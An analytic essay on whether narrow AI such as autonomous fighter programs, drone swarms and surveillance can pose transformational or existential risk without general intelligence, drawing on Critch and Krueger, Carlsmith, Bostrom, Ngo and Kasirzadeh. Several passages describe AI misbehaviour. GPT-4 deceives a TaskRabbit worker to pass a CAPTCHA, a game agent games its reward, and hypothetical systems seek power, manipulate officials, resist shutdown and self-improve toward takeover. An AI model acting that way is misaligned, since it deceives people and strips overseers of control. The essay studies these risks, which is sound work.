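# Whether narrow AI, such as autonomous fighter jets and drones, can pose transformational risk without general intelligence

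## What "narrow", "general" and "transformational" mean

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be competent at most cognitive tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) points out that many scenarios in which AI ends or ruins human civilisation assume AGI or something beyond it. In a smaller body of writing, authors argue that narrower machines could be enough, such as weapons that fly and aim themselves, programs that copy themselves, and automated forces that let a few people do what once took many. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly a result of authors using the same words for different things.

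### A dogfighter and a talker

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a tournament of simulated dogfights, or close-range air combat. Software from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat software from seven other companies and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the colonel who managed the program qualified the result by saying that the machine had won "in this limited environment".

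The programs in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials worked within severe limits. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the runner-up, Lockheed Martin's entry, which also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course five to none. The program reads the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft fifty times per simulated second, with no sensor error, and sets the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. It doesn't fire a gun. Instead, the opponent loses health while it is inside a two-degree cone in front of the nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The rate of loss falls linearly from 1 per second at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. A fight lasts at most 300 seconds. Even this job was big enough that the team split it up, so one part of the program chooses which of three specialised parts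 flies the aircraft at a given moment. The program never has to find an enemy, tell friend from foe, decide whether to fight, or land.

Now take a large language model such as GPT-5. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) equates AGI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests models in ten areas that come from the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. The profile was "jagged": strong where knowledge counts, weak above all in storing long-term memories. A model like that can discuss contract law, air tactics and Portuguese verbs in one sitting, and may still lose the thread of a job that runs for days. (The scores date from October 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.)

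Between them the two systems pull apart four properties that people often run together: skill, breadth, the pursuit of goals, and consciousness.

Skill is how well a system does a given task, and the dogfighting program has more of it in its simulator than an expert pilot. Breadth is how many different tasks a system can do to some acceptable standard, and the language model has far more of it than the dogfighting program. Having one does not give a system the other. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that enough training data can produce skill at a test without implying any general capacity to reason. The dogfighting program is an especially clear example of this kind of skill.

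A system pursues a goal, in the minimal sense used here, when it selects actions because they tend to bring about some result. The dogfighting program does this constantly because its training rewarded it for damaging the other aircraft. A chatbot that answers a question and stops does much less of it, even though it is more general. Goal pursuit therefore doesn't depend on generality, and a very narrow system can have it to a high degree. Consciousness is subjective experience. The dogfighting program would have beaten the F-16 pilot five to none with or without it, though whether consciousness affects danger is a separate question.

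### Performance and generality

"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rates systems on performance and generality. Performance (depth) is how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality (breadth) is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. To be rated as a general system at a given standard, a system must meet that standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. The examples below come from the paper, and the column for general systems is as of September 2023.

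| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
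| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

AlphaFold only predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its amino acid sequence, but it does so better than the world's top scientists. AlphaZero and Stockfish are game-playing programs. The narrow column has examples at every level, including superhuman in the bottom row, so a narrow system can be extremely skilled. The dogfighting programs belong near the superhuman level but not in it, since beating one very good pilot doesn't show that they can beat all pilots, and Morris and colleagues warn that a system may perform worse in use than in a test. They expect a fully self-driving car to rank as exceptional or superhuman narrow AI, which is probably the best civilian guide to how they would class a fighter that flies itself.

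Their scheme classifies systems by what they can do, not how they do it. They therefore leave out consciousness, and add that scientists have no agreed method for detecting it in a machine. Physical ability makes a system more general, but AGI doesn't require it. AGI does require the ability to learn new skills. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a human doing everything to a machine acting alone, so a weapon can be both narrow and fully autonomous. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but designers still decide how much to grant.

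Morris and colleagues lean against the idea that narrow systems pose the largest risks. They expect concerns about existential risk to arise mostly at the exceptional and superhuman levels of *general* AI, and they write that the risks of narrow systems, at every level of skill, likely stem more from human actions such as misuse. They make this point briefly in a paper about definitions, and they call for a fuller analysis. They also don't address how large these risks could be, and risks that stem from human actions can be very large, as those of nuclear weapons are.

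One weakness of the scheme is that it has only two grades of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have objected to this, and their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes graded levels instead. The objection seems right. A drone that can navigate, follow a vehicle and land does more than the dogfighting program and far less than a person, yet the scheme classes both machines as narrow. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks count towards generality and what share of them a system must master. "Narrow" therefore describes one end of a range, with no agreed point at which it stops applying. Missiles and fighter jets are still easy to classify, but language models and the robots that run on them are not.

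The term AGI comes from a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who applied it to machines that could be used in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. The dogfighting program doesn't meet this definition because it covers only one phase of one kind of operation.

### What counts as transformative

"Narrow" and "general" describe a machine, while "transformative" describes what happens to the world because of it. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that precipitates a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. He then gave a more detailed version, under which AI qualifies if it meets any of these descriptions:

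- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages.
- It is "surveillance, autonomous weapons, or other AI-centric technology" and advanced enough to be the most significant driver of such a transition.

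So Karnofsky does not require generality. He says a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, as well as human-like consciousness or emotions, because its impact might come from a small number of domains. But its effect must be enormous, and he counts two such transitions in about ten thousand years. Autonomous weapons that decide a war would fall well short, and he says only that even a dramatic leap in surveillance might or might not qualify, depending on how things played out. Open Philanthropy, the funder for which he was writing, later reported that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it, perhaps because of talk about a "fourth industrial revolution".

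Other sources define transformative AI differently. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, includes any AI, even narrow technologies, that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. Michael Horowitz's 2018 definition covers only AI that "can go beyond a narrow task" but falls short of superintelligence. That wording makes transformative narrow AI a contradiction in terms, but a definition shouldn't settle whether narrow AI can pose transformational risk.

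Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, who collected several of these definitions, build their own on the idea of practically irreversible change: change that no motivated group could undo, given the will, knowledge and resources of the time. Irreversibility alone is a low bar. One of their examples of a technology that the world cannot easily abandon is the QWERTY keyboard. They therefore also ask how broad the change is and how extreme, which gives three levels:

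- *Narrowly transformative AI* could bring practically irreversible change mainly within one domain or sector, "such as warfare or education". The precedent is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- *Transformative AI* could bring such change to most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
- *Radically transformative AI* could do all that and also radically shift the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse social trends that had seemed permanent. The precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which is where Karnofsky set his bar.

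In "narrowly transformative", "narrowly" describes the extent of the effect, not how general the system is. A general system could transform only one sector, and narrow systems might in principle transform a great deal. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that lethal autonomous weapons such as drone swarms could irreversibly alter the nature of conflict, much as nuclear weapons did, through wider use of existing capabilities, without further technical advances. They concede that the effects might spread much further if surveillance led to robust authoritarianism or if autonomous weapons led to an unprecedented war between great powers. They make the comparison with nuclear weapons in one sentence and attach no probability to it.

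An AI system that can do many kinds of tasks does not necessarily have broad effects on society, either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that to change society generally, a technology must also improve over time, spread through the economy and prompt complementary inventions.

### Three sizes of harm

None of these levels measures harm. Electricity transformed nearly everything and was mostly welcome, while a massacre may not change the course of history.

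A *mass-casualty event* kills thousands of people or more, in one attack or campaign, and leaves most of the world intact. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) finds a strong case for classing armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. If that is correct, swarms can cause a mass-casualty event, but it takes further argument to show that they can do greater harm.

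A *global catastrophe* does severe damage across much of the world, on the scale of a world war or worse, but humanity could recover from it. The term has no agreed minimum death toll. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) discusses harm on this scale and locates the danger at the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons.

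An *existential catastrophe* is one from which there is no recovery. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen quote two standard definitions. Nick Bostrom defines it as an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential"; Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include extinction and permanent collapse or dystopia, so a catastrophe could be existential even if most people survived it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, consider only extinction, because they find it more concrete and easier to agree about.

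*Transformational risk* is the chance of harmful change on the scale of a world war, a lasting loss of political freedom, or worse. A drone attack that killed ten thousand people would be an atrocity but would fall below that threshold. Casualty counts alone can't determine whether a risk is transformational, because a lasting loss of political freedom might involve few deaths.

### Sole and contributing causes

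Ord uses "existential risk factor" for something that may not be an existential catastrophe itself but makes one more likely, or leaves people less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival directly but could push the countries involved towards nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen propose that AI already in use can act as a risk factor, without AGI. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* makes a similar claim about autonomous weapons, that they are likely to affect the risk of great-power war and the stability of nuclear deterrence.

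People build, buy and deploy every weapon, so a useful test of whether an AI system causes harm of a given size is whether its own operation, once deployed, is enough to produce that harm. A drone swarm that kills the inhabitants of a city passes this test. An early-warning program that helps start a nuclear war by mistaking a flock of birds for missiles is a contributing cause, because the warheads do the killing. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) finds only one concrete strand of research on catastrophe from military AI. That research concerns AI on platforms that carry strategic weapons, where the AI would mostly be a contributing cause.

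Responsibility can also be spread across many machines. Critch and Krueger, who coined the term "prepotent AI" for systems with effects as large as humanity's own that people cannot stop, stress that a catastrophe could come from many systems interacting with one another and with people, and need not trace back to any single system. They leave open what it means for one system to "bring about" the result, such as whether system A does so if it builds system B and B makes the Earth unsurvivable. This matters in practice for narrow AI, because one dogfighting program threatens nobody outside its simulator, but an army with a hundred thousand narrow machines could be a serious threat.

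Contribution is an easy standard to meet if any contribution counts. Some historians think railway timetables contributed to the outbreak of the First World War, but nobody considers railways an existential risk. The contribution has to be large compared with that of people doing the same work by older means.

Suppose that no machine has general intelligence. Could systems that each do one task or a small family of tasks directly cause a global catastrophe, a lasting loss of political freedom or an existential catastrophe? If not, could they make one markedly more likely than if human pilots, soldiers and police did the same work? Both questions cover systems used singly or in great numbers, whether under human orders or out of human control.

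## The case that narrow systems are enough

People who think that narrow AI could be enough come at the question from different directions, but most of them rely on some version of one short argument:

1. A few single capabilities, if they became strong enough, would give decisive power to the system that has them or to the people who control it.
2. A system can have one of these capabilities without having most of the other abilities that people have.
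3. Therefore a system can pose transformational risk without general intelligence.

The argument is valid if we add the premise that decisive power can do great harm, which few would dispute. Its conclusion is modest, because someone can accept that generality isn't necessary and still think that general systems would be far more dangerous, or that nobody will ever build a narrow system that is powerful enough. Most of the dispute is about whether a system can have the powerful capabilities without the others. Humans have these capabilities together, so history offers few examples of one working alone.

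Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a careful version of the idea that some capabilities bring power by themselves. He counts a system as having "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks which, done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. He doesn't think this requires AGI, and several smaller systems working together can qualify. But significant power is less than decisive power, and Carlsmith admits that his definition includes some systems that might not be very threatening, alone or together. The systems he worries about also make plans and understand how power would help them carry out those plans, which requires more than one narrow skill.

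The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concentrates on general-purpose AI, but it acknowledges that narrow AI can also pose significant risks, and mentions its use in medicine, advertising and banking. "Significant" is a broad term, however. A program that wrongly refuses loans can ruin people without making a catastrophe more likely.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger go furthest in spelling out what decisive power would amount to. An AI system is "prepotent", in their sense, if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

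- *At least as impactful as humanity.* The effects would be at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- *Unstoppable to humanity.* No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group agreed that they should. Merely changing the form it takes doesn't count as stopping it.

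The impact condition roughly matches Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that people can't stop. A "system" here is any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate or share an owner.

Prepotence differs from superintelligence, which Nick Bostrom defined in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. Critch and Krueger's term describes a system's effects on the planet rather than its intellect, so even a process that understands nothing would be prepotent if its effects were large enough and nobody could stop it. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable, but Critch and Krueger think his arguments assume that the system behaves roughly like a rational agent, an assumption they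 would rather not rely on.

The definition of prepotence does not include harm, so Critch and Krueger use a separate argument, the human fragility argument, to link prepotence to extinction. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and temperatures and pressures within certain limits, whereas machines can work on the seabed and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would eliminate at least one of the conditions people need if they continued for long enough. A system that transforms the planet and can't be stopped will therefore probably kill everyone unless its makers take great care to prevent it. Critch and Krueger compare the result to a planet generated at random, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable.

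That comparison probably overstates the danger, because most systems are built for purposes that involve living customers. Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how much coordinated effort developers put into safety, but they don't estimate how much would be enough. They also wrote in 2020 that the AI systems of that time posed no existential risk, because their capabilities and uses were both too limited.

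Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotence is in one respect too demanding for the question of narrow AI. A third world war would be a transformational harm, but it might affect the Earth less than the industrial revolution did. The definition also requires that nobody can stop the system. Suppose a robot army keeps a dictator in power and obeys him perfectly. He could call it off, so a group that included him could stop it, and on a literal reading the army isn't prepotent. Yet it might end political freedom for good. Narrow systems could therefore pose transformational risk without being prepotent, so the case that narrow systems are enough doesn't depend on that concept.

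### How narrow are the three capabilities?

Critch and Krueger list three classes of capability, not all equally narrow, that might make a system prepotent: technological autonomy, replication speed and social acumen. They call these "minimum viable existential risks", meaning that a system with just one of them could threaten human survival without the other capabilities that superintelligence involves. They claim only that such systems are possible in principle.

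A technologically autonomous system could do new and independent research better than the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined. It might build other prepotent systems if directed to, or expand its own scientific activity across the physical world until people could resist it no better than wild animals can resist human industry.

This capability hardly seems narrow. Research at that level requires mathematics, programming, experimental design and long-term planning, and it consists largely of unfamiliar problems. The ability to solve such problems is what separates AGI from narrow AI. Such a system might lack tact and political sense, and so fall short of Bostrom's standard for superintelligence, but it would still be general, or very nearly, by most definitions. Critch and Krueger's example therefore supports their own claim, that superintelligence isn't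 necessary, much better than it supports the claim that narrow AI is enough.

AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a better example. It cannot hold a conversation or plan an experiment, but it has changed structural biology. Researchers who might have spent months working out one structure can now often start from a prediction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that similarly powerful programs could help malicious people cause great damage, for instance by helping them design a pathogen, though they call this speculative. In a partial precedent from chemistry, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals investigated in 2022 whether drug-discovery software could help create toxic compounds resembling the nerve agent VX. Such tools show that a narrow system can change a whole field. But people still have to act on its predictions or designs, and those who make and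 use the substance supply the broader abilities that the program lacks.

The breadth could instead come from a large number of programs. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes "Comprehensive AI Services", a collection of task-focused systems that includes the service of developing new services. Together they could do whatever an AGI could do, without a single general agent running them. Drexler thinks this arrangement could reduce some of the dangers of AGI, but could also empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent. His model is only partly a case for narrow AI, because he intends "comprehensive" to be as broad as "general" is in AGI, which makes the collection general even if its parts aren't. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later critique, objects that he neglected foundation models, the broad models that developers now adapt to many specialised tasks.

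Systems might also combine without anyone planning it. Critch and Krueger imagine that one group deploys a powerful system that lacks some key cognitive ability. Another group then publishes an open-source algorithm, and the system learns about it, uses it to acquire the ability, and becomes prepotent. Neither group built a prepotent system, and arguably neither is solely responsible for it. But the danger arises only once the system gains the missing ability, so the scenario may show how a limited system stops being limited rather than how a narrow one causes harm.

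Replication speed is the strongest candidate for a dangerous capability that is truly narrow. Critch and Krueger describe a system that copies itself and consumes the Earth's physical resources too fast for civilisation to intervene. They compare it to a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent host because it only has to get past the immune system. If machines could copy themselves in the same way, broader capabilities would add little to the danger. Whether they could depends on mining, energy and manufacturing as much as on software, and Critch and Krueger leave the question open.

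The case is mixed for social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger illustrate it with the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one man's highly influential words during a time of political unrest. The example shows how much harm persuasion can do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion, because Hitler also had a party, a police force and an army, and he could change his plans when events changed. Manipulating whole nations would also seem to require a good understanding of politics, economics and history, which is a lot to build into one narrow system.

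Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives a better reason to think that manipulation could be a narrow skill. Developers can collect a lot of data on it, because many people can give detailed feedback on what moved them. The task is fairly isolated, since manipulating one person doesn't depend much on the rest of the world. And the data stays useful because human psychology changes slowly. A program trained this way might be very good at emotionally manipulating people who aren't on their guard, even if it could never win an argument against a careful opponent. That skill wouldn't be nearly enough to take over a country, but a human movement could use it.

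### Risks without an artificial agent

Ngo's argument about manipulation comes from a wider survey of what could go wrong with advanced AI that is narrow and doesn't act as an autonomous agent. He describes the survey as very speculative. It ends with four questions that he thinks should organise the subject:

- What would make a worldwide totalitarian regime more likely?
- What would make war between great powers more likely?
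- What would make it more likely that people misuse AI, or make the misuse more harmful?
- In what ways might AIs or digital copies of human minds be vulnerable, if they matter morally?

Ngo doubts that economic inequality is a catastrophe in itself. He argues that slaves, women and colonised peoples gained better treatment mostly because elites and the public in wealthy countries came to think the old treatment wrong, and only partly because these groups gained bargaining power. Britain ended the slave trade even though doing so was expensive. Poorer citizens who keep their political rights can also press for a share of the wealth that AI creates. The danger of totalitarianism begins when a small group has technology strong enough to hold power against everyone else. The more it relies on machines to control people, the fewer human supporters it needs, and in the extreme case one person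 might be able to rule alone.

Some of this reasoning assumes AGI. Ngo expects inequality to rise sharply after AGI because AI will make most human skills less valuable, much as machines did with the work of horses. The point about needing fewer supporters might hold without AGI, depending on whether narrow systems can guard, watch and, in a coup, fight.

Ngo says less about great-power war, which he considers the most pressing of the ways AI might destabilise relations between states. AI could threaten a country's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, or lead to weapons that favour the attacker or cost much less to build. He says the world now depends on nuclear weapons happening to be easy enough to build that rivals can deter each other, but hard enough that their spread can be prevented. A new weapon of comparable power might not have both properties.

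Ngo discusses misuse in the most detail and finds several of its risks manageable. He separates "mind-hacking", which aims a powerful manipulative program at particular people such as politicians, from mass propaganda. He expects governments to ban the most direct forms of mind-hacking quickly, because the most valuable targets would be members of the elite. Propaganda would probably have a weaker effect on each person, but it would be harder to suppress and would reach people who are less likely to protect themselves, so he thinks it is more likely than mind-hacking to help a totalitarian movement take power.

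Ngo expects AI-driven addiction to be a large public health problem, but nothing worse. Many people avoid heroin because they know what it does, and he thinks people would similarly learn the dangers of addictive software. He is also not very worried about societies depending on one AI system to run the electricity grid or the internet. A bug or virus could then do enormous damage, but the problem is predictable, people already distrust AI, and normal precautions should deal with it.

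That last judgement may be too optimistic. Distrust of computers didn't prevent the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which trading algorithms owned by competing firms produced by interacting with each other. Critch and Krueger use it as an example of what happens when many automated systems interact in ways their owners didn't foresee. But the markets largely recovered the same day, and nothing of lasting importance was lost.

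The question about vulnerable AIs concerns harm that people might do to machines. Ngo worries that an industry on the scale of factory farming could exploit AIs that can suffer, though he says the idea relies on several confusing premises. His clearest example is a digital emulation of a human brain, which would be about as general as the person it copied. So this question doesn't support the case that narrow systems endanger humanity.

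Ngo originally included an argument by another researcher, Paul Christiano, about a "slow-rolling catastrophe". He withdrew it when Christiano said he hadn't meant it to be about narrow, non-agentic AI.

### Many small contributions

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI could contribute to a catastrophe without causing one alone. They trace how AI that existed in 2022, or would soon exist, could worsen dangers that people already recognised. For example, an AI arms race between two nuclear states could make them less willing to cooperate and more willing to skip safety precautions. If the rivalry became military, it would make a nuclear first strike more likely. It would also draw money and attention away from other dangers, such as pandemics. Software that recommends social media posts may also increase political polarisation. Polarised legislatures find it harder to pass laws, including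 laws against existential risks, and a misinformed public is less likely to cooperate in a pandemic.

They also describe a path to permanent dictatorship. Research they cite found AI surveillance in every major region, in both closed autocracies and advanced democracies. If surveillance helped a repressive regime become worldwide and stable, that would be an existential catastrophe under Toby Ord's definition. None of this requires a general system, since surveillance can use very narrow AI such as facial recognition.

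Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw all these connections in a diagram and count them. Relations between states are the most important by this count, because tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider. Relations between states and their citizens affect only one, the stable repressive regime. They admit that the count is speculative at best, since it doesn't account for how strong each connection is. A single strong connection to nuclear war could easily matter more than several weak ones.

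The paper doesn't estimate the size of the effects it describes, which is a serious weakness. For example, its diagram includes the carbon emissions from training AI models, and it cites an estimate of 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide for one language model, or about 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. Emissions on that scale are tiny beside the world's total. The paper also deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could reduce existential risk, and doesn't try to estimate the net effect. It is presented as a first step, and it shows that paths from narrow AI to existential catastrophe exist, but not that AI makes such a catastrophe markedly more likely.

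Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, generalizes this way of thinking. The "decisive" hypothesis is that an existential catastrophe from AI would be an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by one superintelligent system. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems that societies depend on, until some trigger, possibly one that a healthier society would have survived, causes an irreversible collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the same distinction to classify systemic risks, and classes power concentration and mass unemployment as accumulative.

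Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, in which problems that society might have survived individually make one another harder to fix. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, hackers get into homes through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators, and surveillance has spread through democracies. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, riots follow, and people who no longer trust anything can't agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

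One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has carried on. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilisations were less closely connected than ours, and points to COVID-19, which went from a regional outbreak to a global emergency. This is only partly convincing, because the pandemic shows that trouble can spread quickly around the world, but societies recovered from it, and the accumulative hypothesis needs a collapse that they can't recover from. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting causes. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations to test the hypothesis. Until somebody does that work, it is hard to say how much weight the scenario deserves.

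It is also unclear how much of the scenario depends on *narrow* AI. The attack on the power grids might need only specialised software. But the scenario's world of 2040 is also full of personal assistants that serve as advisers and companions, and its AI systems maintain and improve themselves so well that the new jobs people expected never appear in large numbers. Those systems sound fairly general. Kasirzadeh does say that the distinction between decisive and accumulative risk applies to narrower systems with extreme capabilities as well as to AGI. The hypothesis is about catastrophe with no single cause, and the AI systems that contribute to it can be narrow, general or a mixture of the two.

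*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by contrast, treats narrowness as a safety measure. It proposes that developers could train an AI agent only for a specific task, or limit its actions to a specialised domain such as driving a car, until the risk of losing control of it is small enough to accept. It warns, however, that narrow systems might collude with one another. The proposal addresses only machines that escape human control, whereas many of the dangers in Ngo's survey come from machines that do exactly what their owners want.

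## The case that general intelligence makes the difference

Two groups of critics reject the claim that narrow AI can pose transformational risk. One group thinks AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, but only if it is general or close to it. The other expects neither narrow nor general AI to transform the world abruptly, because a technology takes effect through the people who use it, and people take decades to reorganise their lives around a new one.

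### A system that adapts

Suppose someone launches ten thousand armed drones over a city and nobody can call them back. The residents will look for weaknesses. They'll stay indoors, hang nets across the streets, jam the radio links and wait for the batteries to run down. If the drones pick out people by their shape from above, a large umbrella might protect someone until an engineer rewrites the software.

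A system with general intelligence, given the same drones and the same goal, would notice the umbrellas. It could retrain the drones to recognise them, attack the water supply so that people had to come out, or trick an official into opening the shelters. It could also learn any skill it lacked or pay somebody who had it. People defending themselves would therefore have to block every route to its goal, including ones they hadn't thought of, instead of finding one thing it couldn't cope with, as they could against a narrow system.

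In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith compares AI with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or evade the clean-up crew. An agent that seeks power and understands how people might take it away would work against them. A system that doesn't seek power may still do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't resist being shut down to keep that power. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became existential.

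Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a reason to think that a general system could pick up whatever it lacked. A system that can learn can raise its own intelligence, he argues, which puts all other intellectual abilities within its "indirect reach". *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading notes on the book, lists six "superpowers" that might matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world:

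- *Intelligence amplification*, to make itself more intelligent.
- *Strategising*, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- *Social manipulation*, to win support and escape human control.
- *Hacking*, to steal hardware, money and infrastructure.
- *Technology research*, to create weapons, surveillance or space transport.
- *Economic productivity*, to earn money to spend on the takeover.

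Flying and shooting aren't on the list, and military force appears only as a product of research. Even a superb dogfighting program can't turn its skill into money or better software, but a system that excelled at AI research could in principle use that skill to gain every other item on the list. Intelligence amplification may not be the only starting point. *Superintelligence 8* suggests that a system good enough at manipulation could get human researchers to improve it, and that enough money, earned or stolen, might work nearly as well.

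This supports the other side a little. If a system can use one research skill to acquire the rest, it could be narrow at release and become general later, so its initial narrowness would be no safeguard. A person who controls force can also very easily turn it into other kinds of power. A commander with a loyal army can get money, engineers and newspapers without being good at finance, engineering or journalism.

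*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's logic from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, attributes to him the premise that a superintelligence could take control of any resource on Earth, including people. Another premise is that intelligence is largely independent of final goals, so a highly intelligent system wouldn't necessarily be kind. Since power helps with almost any goal, a superintelligence might seek it even if its makers had given it a harmless-sounding job. Bostrom concludes that if machine intelligence grew explosively, existential catastrophe would be a plausible default outcome.

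Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that when developers specify a narrow system's task badly, the bad results, unlike those of a general system, stay within that system's domain, so they are limited in scope even when they are dire. In one of its examples, a program trained to collect points in a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race, which affected only the game.

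Its other examples are less reassuring. One is GPT-4, which pretended to be a person with impaired vision to trick a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into helping it past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out. It is a stretch to call GPT-4 narrow, and lying to a stranger to get past a security check hardly counts as staying within a domain. Even a system that does stay within a small domain could cause great harm, such as the early-warning program that mistakes birds for missiles.

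The strength of the adaptation argument depends mainly on how long the harm takes. To kill everyone or rule forever, a system would have to overcome survivors who had years to study it, so the argument is strong for those outcomes. A swarm that kills fifty thousand people in an afternoon doesn't need to adapt, any more than a nuclear warhead does. And if the swarm belongs to an army, the army's engineers can rewrite its software to counter defenses such as umbrellas.

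### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith doesn't use generality to mark out the dangerous systems. He thinks that the usual contrast between narrow AI and AGI blurs two different things: how well a system can pick up new tasks, and how well it does the tasks it already has. He looks for three properties instead:

- *Advanced capability.* This is the property described earlier, superhuman skill at some tasks that bring power. His examples include scientific research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion.
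- *Agentic planning.* It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Its model is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

Some narrow systems already plan. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, uses a model of the game to choose its moves, and Carlsmith counts it and various self-driving cars as agentic planners. A thermostat isn't an agentic planner, and neither is a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it uses the plan to choose its own actions.

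The narrow planners lack strategic awareness. Carlsmith's rough test for it is whether a system's models would let it answer, about as well as a person could, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo's model covers only the Go board. The dogfighting program from DARPA's tournament receives the positions of two aircraft and has no representation of the air force that owns them.

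Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe has six steps, and he gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. By 2070, people can build systems with all three properties at an affordable cost.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
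5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

In 2021 he put the chance of all six at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable.

These conditions put Carlsmith closer than Bostrom to the view that narrow AI is enough. A system could meet all three if it were excellent at hacking and strategy but very bad at poetry and plumbing. Carlsmith also allows a planner to consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans by itself. But he still requires strategic awareness. A system that understands power over people well enough to plan around it must have learned a great deal about the world, which makes it much broader than a program that flies a jet.

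Someone who thinks narrow AI is enough can accept all three conditions but deny that a machine has to meet them alone. Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. The people who built it supplied the understanding of nuclear politics that it lacked. A dictator and an army of narrow machines likewise meet all three conditions together, because the dictator supplies the strategic awareness.

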